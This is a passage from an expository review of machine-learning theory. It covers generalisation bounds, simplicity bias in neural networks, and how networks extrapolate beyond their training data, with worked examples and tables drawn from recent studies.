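The same polynomial can follow more complicated curves and, like the networks in the random-label experiment, fit pure noise exactly. Wilson also compared a penalised polynomial of degree 15 with unpenalised ones of degrees 2 and 15, using between 10 and 100 training points from three functions. On average over 100 repetitions, the penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others at every sample size.

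A Gaussian process gives a closer match to the original experiment. Wilson and Izmailov (2020) changed a growing share of the CIFAR-10 training labels and fitted a Gaussian process exactly to all the labels, changed and unchanged. Its accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share increased. The marginal likelihood also fell, both for the Gaussian process and for a deep network. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel learns no features, so this behaviour does not depend on feature learning.

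Fitting a wrong label exactly can do little harm to predictions elsewhere. In the earlier Gaussian process example with one observation, y = 1 at x = 0, a noise variance of 0.1 gave a prediction of 0.91 at x = 0. If we replace the noise with an extremely narrow bump of height 0.1 in the kernel, the prediction at exactly x = 0 becomes 1, but immediately beside it the prediction is still 0.91, and farther away nothing changes. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021) that finds a similar split in linear regression and simplified networks, where a smooth component makes the predictions and a spiky one fits the noise.

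An exact fit can do more harm if it spreads the noise. Suppose a random 10% of the labels in a two-category problem are wrong. Nearest-neighbour prediction with k = 1 copies each wrong label to the whole area around it, so it disagrees with about 18% of new labels. A predictor that confined the wrong labels to narrow spikes would disagree with only 10%, the lowest possible rate.

### A bound that depends on the prior

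Wilson argues that long-established theorems already explain how such flexible models can generalise. The simplest is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, list the possible models and give each model h a prior probability P(h), so that the probabilities add up to at most 1. For n independent examples and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds for every model on the list at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

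true loss ≤ training loss + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality: the chance that a given model's true loss exceeds its training loss by more than t is at most e^(−2nt²). For each model h, we set this bound equal to P(h)·δ and solve for t, which gives the square root above. The chance that at least one model exceeds its limit is then at most the sum of these bounds, which is no more than δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every model is within its limit, including the one training selects.

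A computer stores weights with finite precision, so it can represent only a finite number of networks. One way to give them prior probabilities is by file size. If a compressed network takes up C bits, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C, where the last term covers the cost of stating the file's length. For a network of 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, this comes to about 55,474. With a million examples and 95% confidence, the gap is then at most

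√[(55,474 + 3.0) / 2,000,000] = 0.167.

A network of this size with a training error of 2% therefore has a true error of at most about 19%. The table shows how the limit changes with file size.

| Size of the network | Limit on the gap, with a million examples |
|---|---|
| 8,000 bits | 0.053 |
| 80,000 bits | 0.167 |
| 800,000 bits | 0.53 |
| 32 million bits (a million ordinary weights, uncompressed) | 3.3 |

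The bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters, but it requires a great deal of compression. Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and others that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with 95% confidence. To get that figure from 50,000 examples with the formula above, the network would have to be compressed to fewer than 4,000 bits and make no training errors. Lotfi and colleagues used a tighter bound from the PAC-Bayes family.

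PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a model drawn at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from the prior, apart from some small terms. Suppose a million settings of the weights work equally well, and each has prior probability 10^−20. The term is ln(10^20), or about 46, for one particular setting, and ln(10^14), or about 32, for a setting drawn uniformly from the million. Networks whose weights can vary without raising the loss therefore have better guarantees. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress better after training, in which case their bounds improve with size.

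These bounds can distinguish real labels from random ones. With ten categories, any function chosen in advance has only a 10^−n chance of matching n random labels. The functions that match will therefore almost certainly have a combined prior probability of about 10^−n or less. For any of them, the square root is at least about 1.07, however large n is, so the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Wilson cites experiments by Dziugaite and Roy (2017) in which a PAC-Bayes bound was informative for networks trained on real digits and uninformative for networks trained on noise.

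The bounds are much less successful when the data mix signal with noise. If 10% of the labels in a two-category problem are wrong at random, a model that fits them all has to encode which ones are wrong. This adds at least about 0.325n to ln(1/P(h)), so the upper bound on the true error stays at or above 0.40 however much data there is. A sharper version for models without training errors lowers this to 0.28, but the actual error could be as low as 0.10. A model that did not fit the wrong labels would have a much better guarantee. Wilson's bounds can therefore explain why networks generalise from clean data that they fit exactly, but not why fitting noise exactly can be nearly harmless.

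### The functions that random weights produce

A soft preference for simple functions could explain why networks generalise well only if they have such a preference. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) looked for one in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by drawing weights at random and recording which functions resulted.

In one experiment, researchers used functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so a list of 128 yes-or-no answers specifies any such function, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). They measured each function's complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives low values to lists with repeated patterns. They then drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times. The probability that the network computed a given function fell roughly exponentially with that function's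 complexity.

How quickly probability falls with complexity matters because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. Suppose there are about 2^K functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2^−K, every level of complexity has the same total probability. If the probability falls only as 2^(−K/2), the functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times as probable as those of complexity 20, so a randomly drawn function will almost always be complex. With small random weights, Mingard and colleagues' networks spread probability almost evenly across levels of complexity.

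Their networks used tanh, an S-shaped activation function, so they could weaken the preference by drawing larger weights. When the weights had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but complex functions together had most of the probability. They could therefore test whether the preference affects generalisation without changing the architecture.

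Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starts for each target. Networks with the strong preference for simple functions predicted simple targets much better than networks with the weak preference, but both did badly on very complex targets. For comparison, the researchers picked functions uniformly at random from the 2^64 that fit the training inputs, and these did no better than chance.

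In another test, with 100 training inputs, the researchers discarded every function above a chosen complexity. The unbiased method made more errors as they raised the limit above the target's complexity. The limit made little difference to the network with the strong preference, because it rarely learned complex functions. This is good evidence for Wilson's claim that a soft preference can replace a hard restriction, at least for small functions with measurable complexity.

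A PAC-Bayes bound connects these random draws to prediction error. If a randomly drawn network fits all m training examples with probability p, the error of the networks that fit is roughly at most

ln(1/p) / m.

For example, if one in a billion random draws of the weights fits 100 examples, the bound is 0.21. If only one in 10^20 does, it is 0.46. The bound is lower when the functions that random weights tend to produce resemble the target.

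People train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which might favour different functions from random sampling. Mingard and colleagues report that in an earlier comparison, across many data sets and architectures, training reached each function roughly as often as drawing random weights and keeping only those that fit the training data. They found the same for their seven-input functions. Because the match is only approximate, the training method could still matter. They stress that why networks generalise at all is a different question from why some generalise better than others.

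### Architecture, optimiser or data

The comparison with random sampling suggests that the preference comes mainly from the architecture, and Wilson takes the same view. He cites experiments in which gradient descent on the full training set, without the randomness of small batches, did nearly as well as the stochastic version. In others, drawing random weights until the loss was low enough gave competitive accuracy. He suggests that as networks grow, the weight settings that fit the data and generalise well come to outnumber those that fit it but generalise badly, so almost any method of finding a fit will find one that generalises well.

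More recent evidence suggests that training plays a larger role. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 25 different sizes of starting weights, ten times each. With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, stochastic gradient descent fitted over 99.5% of the training labels from every starting size. But accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this difference.

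The starting size mattered much less with other training methods. The table shows the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between the best and worst starting sizes.

| Training method | Batches of 16 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 | 26.5 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
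| Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01 and a penalty on the weights | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

A well-tuned standard method eliminated the difference and gave the highest accuracy in the study, 94.2%. It combined a high learning rate with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation.

The network f(x) = abx, which has two weights, shows how the learning rate can have this effect. Let g be the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab. A step with learning rate η changes a to a − ηgb and b to b − ηga, which multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²g². With infinitely small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the final weights reflect the starting ones. Finite steps shrink it, but only in proportion to η², so even very long training at a low learning rate has little effect on it. A penalty on the weights shrinks it in proportion to η, which is much faster. Das and colleagues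 prove results of this kind for linear networks and use them as a guide to the larger networks, where the predicted timescales roughly match the measurements.

Das and colleagues conclude that the preference that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, whether explicit or a side effect of the training method, and not from the functions that random weights produce. The results for slow gradient descent support this in one respect. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network and so cancels most of the effect of a layer's overall weight size. The size of the starting weights should therefore have had little influence on which functions random weights produced, yet it changed accuracy by up to 26.5 points. Networks with larger starting weights may have learned their features less thoroughly, as in the earlier example with two inputs.

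But the experiment varied only the size of the starting weights, and every run used much the same kind of convolutional network, so it does not show that the architecture is unimportant. A training method can erase the effect of the weights' starting size and still depend heavily on which functions the architecture makes easy to reach. Das and colleagues also tested only one data set, and they name larger networks and language models as the most pressing cases to try next.

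How much a preference for simple functions helps also depends on the data. With the same architecture and training method, Mingard and colleagues' networks did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no preference can help equally with every target.

### When simplicity hurts

A preference for simple functions can lead a network to rely on the wrong features. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels, measured as the bits needed to describe a model plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. Only the number of correction bits grows with the number of examples, so more complex models become worthwhile with more data, as they do under the free-energy formula.

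Suppose a picture contains a digit, a colour and a small watermark, and each helps to predict the label. The colour rule is easy to describe but often wrong, while the watermark rule is accurate but requires memorising many patterns. With the invented figures below, the colour rule gives the shortest description up to 3,000 examples, the digit rule between 3,000 and 90,000, and the watermark rule above 90,000.

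| Rule | Bits to describe the rule | Bits per example for corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 |
| Digit shape | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Watermark | 10,000 | 0.1 |

If the colour is related to the label only because of how someone collected the data, the preference for simplicity hurts when there are few examples, and more data help. If the watermark is the accidental feature instead, the preference keeps the network from relying on it until the data set is large enough to justify memorising the watermark patterns. More data can then make the network less reliable on pictures from another source.

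Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. They varied how informative and how complex the features were, estimated where the shortest description should change from one feature to another, and trained networks on data sets of different sizes. The predicted and observed changes correlated at 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually between features, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

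The agreement is impressive, but the theory relied on measurements from trained networks. Marty and colleagues estimated how many bits a rule takes to describe by training networks on data where only the relevant feature was informative and adding up their excess loss while they were still learning. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment therefore shows that how quickly networks learn each feature alone predicts which one they use when several are available. It is weaker evidence that networks prefer functions that are simple in some independent sense.

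### Simplicity and assumptions about the world

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations owe their appeal to an older and better-founded use of simplicity. In the classical theory, a whole class of models counts as simple if its members cannot fit arbitrary labels, and a theorem links this property to a small gap between training error and true error. The newer explanations instead appeal to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, which might mean that it has small weights or a short description. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, no theorem links this kind of simplicity to good generalisation without an assumption about the problem.

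They add that the simplicity of an individual model depends on the language used to describe it, since a function with a short description in one encoding can have a long one in another. The number of parameters is no more reliable as a measure of simplicity, because the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension. A small class containing only complicated functions still has low capacity, so the classical guarantee applies to it.

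Simplicity plays no essential part in Wilson's bound, which looks like a counterexample because it gives each model its own limit. The bound holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, so it doesn't require simple functions to be more likely to be true. It gives a strong guarantee for any function that is assigned a high prior probability in advance and then fits the data, even if the function is complicated. Suppose someone gives a prior probability of one half to a single bizarre function with an enormous description. If that function happens to fit a million examples, the bound limits its gap to 0.0014, far less than the 0.167 for a network of 80,000 bits.

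The bound is useful only if a model that the prior favours also fits the data. Such a model almost never exists for random labels, whatever the prior. One apparently does exist for photographs, which depends on the photographs as well as the networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about PAC-Bayes bounds, noting that Lotfi and colleagues themselves appeal to the structure of real data to explain why their compressed networks fit.

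The objection is strong against the claim that a preference for short descriptions explains low error on new images by itself, since the images must also have regularities that short descriptions can capture. It is weaker against the bound, which limits a particular network's true error once someone has compressed the network and measured its training error, without assuming that the world is simple. The bound still needs independent examples from one distribution, as the classical theory does. The classical theory also needs its chosen class to contain a good model, and no theorem guarantees that either. The contrast between the old and new uses of simplicity is therefore less sharp than Sterkenburg and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge in a footnote that Wilson's bound is essentially a classical one with description lengths as weights.

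Wilson replies to the point about language that a program can translate any general-purpose programming language into another, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the size of the translator. He estimates this size at a few kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data but can matter a great deal for smaller data sets. With a million examples, a 10-kilobyte translator would by itself raise the limit from almost nothing to 0.167, and for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 even one kilobyte would raise it to 0.24.

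Simplicity could still be a useful guide in practice if some measure of it predicts generalisation reliably. Zhang, Li and colleagues propose one called effective degree in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026). They fit a polynomial to the network's output along a straight line between two training inputs. Effective degree is higher when the fit relies more on high-order terms. Across 27 ways of training a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the gap between training and test accuracy was 0.94. They also report that penalising effective degree during training improved accuracy on images and text. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because the penalty changes simplicity directly. The measure depends on a choice of language too, since changing how the inputs are represented changes the straight lines between them.

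Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several ways to justify a preference for simplicity. One is to assume that the world is simple, which they find hard to believe as a general claim. Another is to argue that people may make simple patterns more likely by how they choose, label and organise data. A third is to look for structure in a particular kind of data. Batterman and Woodward (2025) do this for photographs, whose statistics follow characteristic power laws, and think deep networks are well suited to exploiting these laws. Other kinds of data may call for a different preference. Teney and others (2025) argue that the simplicity preference of ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to tables.

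## What flexible models predict outside their training data

An inductive bias matters most where there are no data to correct it. In the running example, the training set is 61 points on the parabola y = x² with x between −3 and 3, and the true value at x = 10 is 100. The table compares four methods that all follow the curve closely inside the interval. The last method is a Gaussian process with a mean of zero, a length scale of 1 and almost no noise.

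| Method | Prediction at x = 10 | Prediction at x = 100 | Behaviour beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (equal to the true value) | 100 | 10,000 | Continues the parabola |
| Nearest neighbour, k = 1 | 9 | 9 | Copies the output at x = 3 |
| ReLU network, 12 units | 47.5 | 542.5 | Continues its last line segment |
| Gaussian process | 0 | 0 | Returns to its prior mean |

The last segment of this hand-set network has a slope of 5.5. If a trained network's last segment matched the parabola's slope of 6 at x = 3, it would predict 51 at x = 10.

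The Gaussian process does indicate greater uncertainty away from the data, where its posterior variance rises back to the prior variance. But the analyst chose that variance too. With a prior standard deviation of 5, roughly the size of the training outputs, the 95% range at x = 10 runs from −10 to 10, and the true value lies far outside it.

The quadratic is right only because the analyst guessed the correct form. If the outputs came from an instrument that cannot read above 9, the 61 points would be the same, but nearest neighbours would be right at x = 10 and the quadratic would be wrong by 91.

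### Why the data cannot choose

Let g(x) be zero up to x = 3 and e^(−1/(x − 3)) beyond it. This function is smooth everywhere, including at x = 3. For any number c, the curve

y = x² + c·g(x)

equals the parabola between −3 and 3. At x = 10 it equals 967 if c is 1,000, and about 0 if c is −115. The sine added to the parabola in an earlier example was zero only at the training inputs, so denser points would have revealed it. No number of points between −3 and 3 can reveal the value of c.

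Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) state in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* that, for any finite window of inputs, infinitely many processes agree within the window to any chosen tolerance but differ by arbitrarily large amounts outside it. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, does not help distinguish these processes, because the held-back data comes from the same window.

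They also consider two processes that differ slightly on the window, by ε in root mean square. With n examples and noise of standard deviation σ, any test based on the data will, for at least one of the two processes, identify it correctly with probability at most

Φ(√n·ε / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε is 0.01, σ is 1 and there are 100 examples, this limit is 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. With a million examples the limit is almost 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. This second result therefore matters only when noise hides the difference, whereas the argument about exact agreement needs no noise at all.

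### What breaks the tie

The training data do not determine predictions outside their range, which depend instead on the assumptions built into the model and its inputs. Aguilar and colleagues show this with a sine wave. Between −π and π, sin x differs from a certain polynomial of degree 9 by at most 0.007, but at 3π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

In one experiment, a network with five hidden layers was trained on noise-free values of sin x between −π and π, then tested between π and 3π. One version received x as input, and another received sin x and cos x. The experiment was repeated with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tabular data. Errors are average absolute errors, given as a percentage of the target's average absolute value.

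| Model | Input | Error inside the window | Error outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The features work because they repeat every 2π. Each test input has the same sine and cosine as some input in the training window, so the model never receives a new pair of values. The target, sin x, is also one of the features, so ordinary linear regression on them makes no error. The experiment demonstrates the principle clearly, but with a target that suits the features. The network's predictions from these features have an error of 99.8% when scored against the polynomial instead of the sine.

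Pretraining can supply a similar assumption. TimesFM, a transformer pretrained to forecast time series, continued the sine with an error of 8.9% without any special features. When given values of the polynomial instead, it still predicted something close to a sine wave.

A good fit inside the window is weak evidence that the assumption is right. In a related test on periodic functions of several inputs, Aguilar and colleagues gave networks features whose frequency was 10% too low. The error inside the window was 0.004, lower than the 0.008 with the correct frequency, but outside it was about 30 times higher.

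Even with the right features, a model may fail to extend a pattern beyond its training data. The function 4^(x − 1) could also explain noisy values of x² between 1 and 2, since the two functions agree at both ends, but at x = 10 it reaches 262,144 while x² is only 100. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns x² into a straight line. Unlike the sine features, logarithms do not bring the test inputs back into the training range, so the model still has to extend the line. Linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, but a network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%, about as bad as without them.

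Aguilar and colleagues suggest choosing between sets of features by testing each one on a strip of data just beyond the inputs used for training. In 300 trials with the sine, this test always picked the periodic features, while cross-validation picked them 81% of the time. The test is sensible and takes little compute, but it doesn't check predictions beyond the strip.

### Straight lines beyond the data

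For ReLU networks, the default continuation is a straight line. A finite ReLU network has finitely many kinks, so it must eventually become linear along any straight path. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, worked out how soon this happens in very wide networks. Choose a direction v and move outwards from the origin through the points tv. The theorem states that there is a constant slope β such that, for any tolerance ε and any step h > 0,

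|[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)]/h − β| < ε

once t is of the order of 1/ε. The gap between the network's slope and β therefore shrinks like 1/t. The value of β depends on the training data and on the direction.

The theorem assumes a network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the fixed-kernel regime of infinitely wide networks. In that regime the kinks hardly move from their random starting positions. With one input and standard normal weights and biases, only about 6% of the units have a kink more than 10 from zero, and 0.6% have one more than 100 away, so fewer units bend the function farther out.

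Real networks behaved as the theorem predicts even when they did not meet its conditions. Xu and colleagues varied the depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and found that straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions along directions outside the training range. The predictions began to straighten almost at the edge of the data. As a result, the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots.

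The networks did well on linear targets, but only with suitable training data. Xu and colleagues proved that, under the same conditions, the network converges to a linear target everywhere as the number of examples grows, provided that the training distribution covers a connected region reaching in every direction from the origin, such as a square centred on it. Errors outside the training data were much larger when some inputs were always positive in that data or one was constant. Linear regression needs less varied data because it can represent only linear functions.

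Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh curve well if the training range was wide enough, but they did not extrapolate other curves well. Two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated a quadratic well, but four-layer versions failed because repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree.

### Drift towards a constant

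In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of image and text networks tend to move towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. For squared loss, that prediction is the average training output, and for a classifier it is each category's share of the training labels.

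They tested this on eight data sets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. Some of the shifts were artificial, such as corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and blurred portraits in a task of predicting age. Others were natural:

- from photographs of objects to sketches and artistic renditions of them
- from product pictures of household items to clip art
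- from some subtypes of animals and objects to others in the same categories
- from one country's skin images to another's
- from one group of Amazon reviewers to another

Kang and colleagues measured the size of each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant. The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker, because Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified, and wrong predictions tend to be less confident even without a shift.

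One explanation is that the weights in a trained network's later layers respond mostly to a few directions that training inputs use heavily. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on the biases, which are the same for every input. Suppose the final layer adds a bias of 5, the average output, to a signal that usually lies between −4 and 4. If an unfamiliar input's signal is a tenth of the usual size, the predictions lie between 4.6 and 5.4.

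Measurements on networks for digits and photographs support each part of this account. In the later layers, the signal shrank as Kang and colleagues rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs. When they set the signal to zero, the biases alone gave almost exactly the best constant prediction. They also prove a version of the account for very deep and wide two-category ReLU classifiers, in which each layer ends up passing on little more than a single direction.

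They report two exceptions. Digits deliberately altered to fool a classifier produced larger signals than ordinary digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened with portraits containing impulse noise, which changes scattered pixels drastically, although blurred portraits followed the usual pattern. The network predicted older ages for the noisy faces, perhaps because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore produce a strong signal if it contains a pattern that the network uses.

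Where the drift does occur, the designer can choose which prediction the network drifts towards. Kang and colleagues considered a task with a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common categories, the average reward for always giving the same label is −3.5. A network trained to predict the rewards drifts towards −3.5 for every label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often as the images become less like its training photographs. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same photographs to predict the category, almost never abstained.

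### When each pattern appears

Outside their training data, some networks make predictions that grow without limit along straight lines, while others return to a constant. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference mainly to the type of network. A classifier's probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, and normalisation layers limit the values inside a network. A plain regression network with few inputs has neither restriction.

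This is only part of the answer, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinking signals in networks without normalisation, and bounded probabilities don't have to move towards the average. Suppose one of two categories scores 2 higher than the other, which gives it a probability of 0.88. If that lead grows in proportion to distance from the training data, it is 20 at ten times the distance, and the probability is almost exactly 1. Rocha and colleagues themselves cite a proof that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their data.

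The direction in which the inputs change probably matters more. Suppose that x₁ varies in the training data while x₂ stays close to zero, and that the network has learned

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 3x₁,

where 5 is the average output. At (10, 0) it predicts 35, on a straight line, as in the theorem of Xu and colleagues. At (0, 10) it predicts 5, the best constant.

Xu and colleagues consider inputs that move farther and farther out along one direction. The corrupted photographs and sketches have pixel values in much the same range as the training images, but in patterns that the later layers barely respond to. Kang and colleagues' theorem limits the length of the input to 1. Doubling the input to a ReLU network without biases doubles its output, so the same network can give tiny outputs for unfamiliar patterns and still have outputs that grow linearly along every direction it responds to.

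### Physical laws and exact representation

Physical laws often hold far beyond the measurements that first supported them. Under Kepler's third law, for example, the time a planet takes to orbit its star is proportional to a^1.5/M^0.5, where a is the planet's average distance from the star and M is the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on 1,881 known planets that are less than half the Earth-Sun distance from their stars, and tested them on 481 planets farther out.

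| Model | Inputs | Error on nearer planets | Error on farther planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Distance and mass | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Network | Their logarithms | 4.4% | 60.9% |
| Linear regression | Their logarithms | 4.2% | 3.8% |

The regression estimated the exponents as 1.493 and −0.493, very close to Kepler's. The network with the same inputs fitted the nearer planets about as well, but its predictions beyond them did not follow the law.

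Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, attribute the difference between networks and physical laws to their building blocks, which they classify by the differential equations each function satisfies. A law can combine terms that oscillate, grow and decay, while a network repeats one kind of unit. They show that a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves far in either direction. In summarizing this result, they say the flattening occurs at the border of the training interval, but their proof covers only the limit at large distances. How soon the network flattens depends on its weights. The function tanh(0.01x), for example, is still almost straight at x = 10.

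They also tested a network that adds up subnetworks of different depths. Its squared error outside the training range was 0.082 for a sine, compared with 1.172 for a standard network, and 0.149 compared with 0.218 for a quadratic. Its error was higher for a tanh curve, at 0.0076 compared with 0.0018. On electricity data, the new network reduced the error from 15.0 to 11.5 for the shortest forecasts but only from 12.2 to 12.0 for the longest. It still uses sigmoid units, so by the same theorem its predictions must also flatten eventually.

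Rocha and colleagues propose the stricter criterion that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if it computes the mechanism behind the data exactly. A ReLU network can exactly represent functions made of straight pieces, but no others. After training on an interval around zero, it should therefore continue |x| almost perfectly outside that interval but fail on x². The training data must also cover every kink. Training on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth does not reveal the other 47, even though a ReLU network can represent the whole function.

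One experiment trained networks with 64 units on x² between −3 and 3 to see how different activation functions fail outside that range. A sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, rose on both sides. GELU itself is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other, but fitting a parabola usually takes units facing both ways. At x = 200 the GELU network predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

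The criterion explains these cases well, but the word "only" is too strong. An inexact model can be accurate for some distance beyond its data, even if its error grows farther out. The criterion is also hard to apply in advance, because the analyst has to know the true mechanism to tell whether a model represents it exactly, and the data inside the window are not enough to show this.

### Assumptions that make extrapolation provable

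Standard guarantees for a shifted test distribution bound the test error by the error on the training distribution plus the distance between the two distributions. More data reduces the training-distribution error but not the distance, so the guarantees are of little use for large shifts. *Into the Danger Zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) instead makes a strong assumption about the target and proves that the error outside the training range goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

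They assume that the target is holomorphic, meaning that it extends smoothly to complex numbers and equals a power series near every point. This rules out the function g used above, which cannot be written as a power series near x = 3, and |x|, which ReLU networks extrapolate well.

When a model has one input and is trained on values between −1 and 1, how far it can reliably extrapolate depends on how far the function extends into the complex numbers before it breaks down. The function 1/(1 + x²) is smooth for every real x but infinite at i and −i. The largest ellipse with foci at −1 and 1 that avoids these points crosses the real line at ±1.41, so the guarantee stops short of 1.41.

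Stability is a further difficulty. If two quadratics differ by 0.001 in root mean square between −3 and 3, they differ by at most 0.037 at x = 10. Under the same conditions, two polynomials of degree 10 can differ by more than 110,000. A more flexible polynomial can follow more targets, but it also magnifies tiny errors in the data enormously. Keeping the degree low enough for stability makes the error shrink more slowly.

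Functions of many inputs lose less from this restriction, because their errors shrink more slowly even inside the training range. Adcock and colleagues give each input i a number bᵢ, which is small if the target is very smooth in that input, and the target as a whole a budget ε. Suppose the training inputs lie between −1 and 1 and we want predictions between −ω and ω. If

(ζ^(2/p − 1) − 1)·(b₁ + b₂ + …) < ε, where ζ = ω + √(ω² − 1),

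then with m noise-free examples the error is of order m^(1 − 1/p), apart from logarithmic factors. The number p lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller p means a faster rate but a shorter reach. The theorem has some further conditions when there are infinitely many inputs.

For example, if ε is 1 and the bᵢ add up to 0.1, the error falls like 1/m for ω up to 1.34 and like 1/√m for ω up to 1.81. The guarantee covers every test distribution inside the larger box, including one whose inputs all lie outside the original range.

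Adcock and colleagues' theorem for neural networks uses tanh networks designed to imitate polynomials, and they acknowledge that these networks do no better than the polynomials themselves. In their experiments, they also trained an ordinary fully connected network on examples of a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing. With more examples, its predictions improved outside the training range, though more slowly than inside it. This is encouraging for smooth scientific problems, but data from inside the range cannot confirm that the target is smooth enough beyond it.

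### The convex-hull dispute

With many inputs, a common way to mark where the data end is the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training inputs. It consists of their weighted averages, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. On this definition, a prediction is interpolation inside the hull and extrapolation outside it. (This differs from the other meaning of interpolation, an exact fit to the training data.)

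Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new inputs almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly over a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point almost certainly lies inside the hull if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and almost certainly outside if there are fewer. For 100 dimensions, this threshold is about 11 trillion points. A new point is outside the hull if it lies farther than every training point in even one direction, and in high dimensions there are too many directions for a new point to avoid this.

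They found the same with real images, both in the pixels and in learned features. The table shows the share of test images inside the hull for features chosen at random from the 512 in a pretrained network.

| Data set | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Even if images lie on a curved surface of much lower dimension, new images can still fall outside the hull of the training data. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional, but a new point on it always lies outside the hull of the others. With 1,000 evenly spaced training points on a circle of radius 1, a new point halfway along the arc between two neighbors is outside the hull by only 0.000005. The hull definition counts this as extrapolation, although the new point is very close to the training data.

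Balestriero and colleagues conclude that networks in use are extrapolating and that extrapolation in this sense is a poor indicator of how well a model will predict. Both conclusions follow from the definition, and neither implies that networks can continue a parabola to x = 10. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that generalisation in high dimensions requires this kind of extrapolation even if the distribution never changes.

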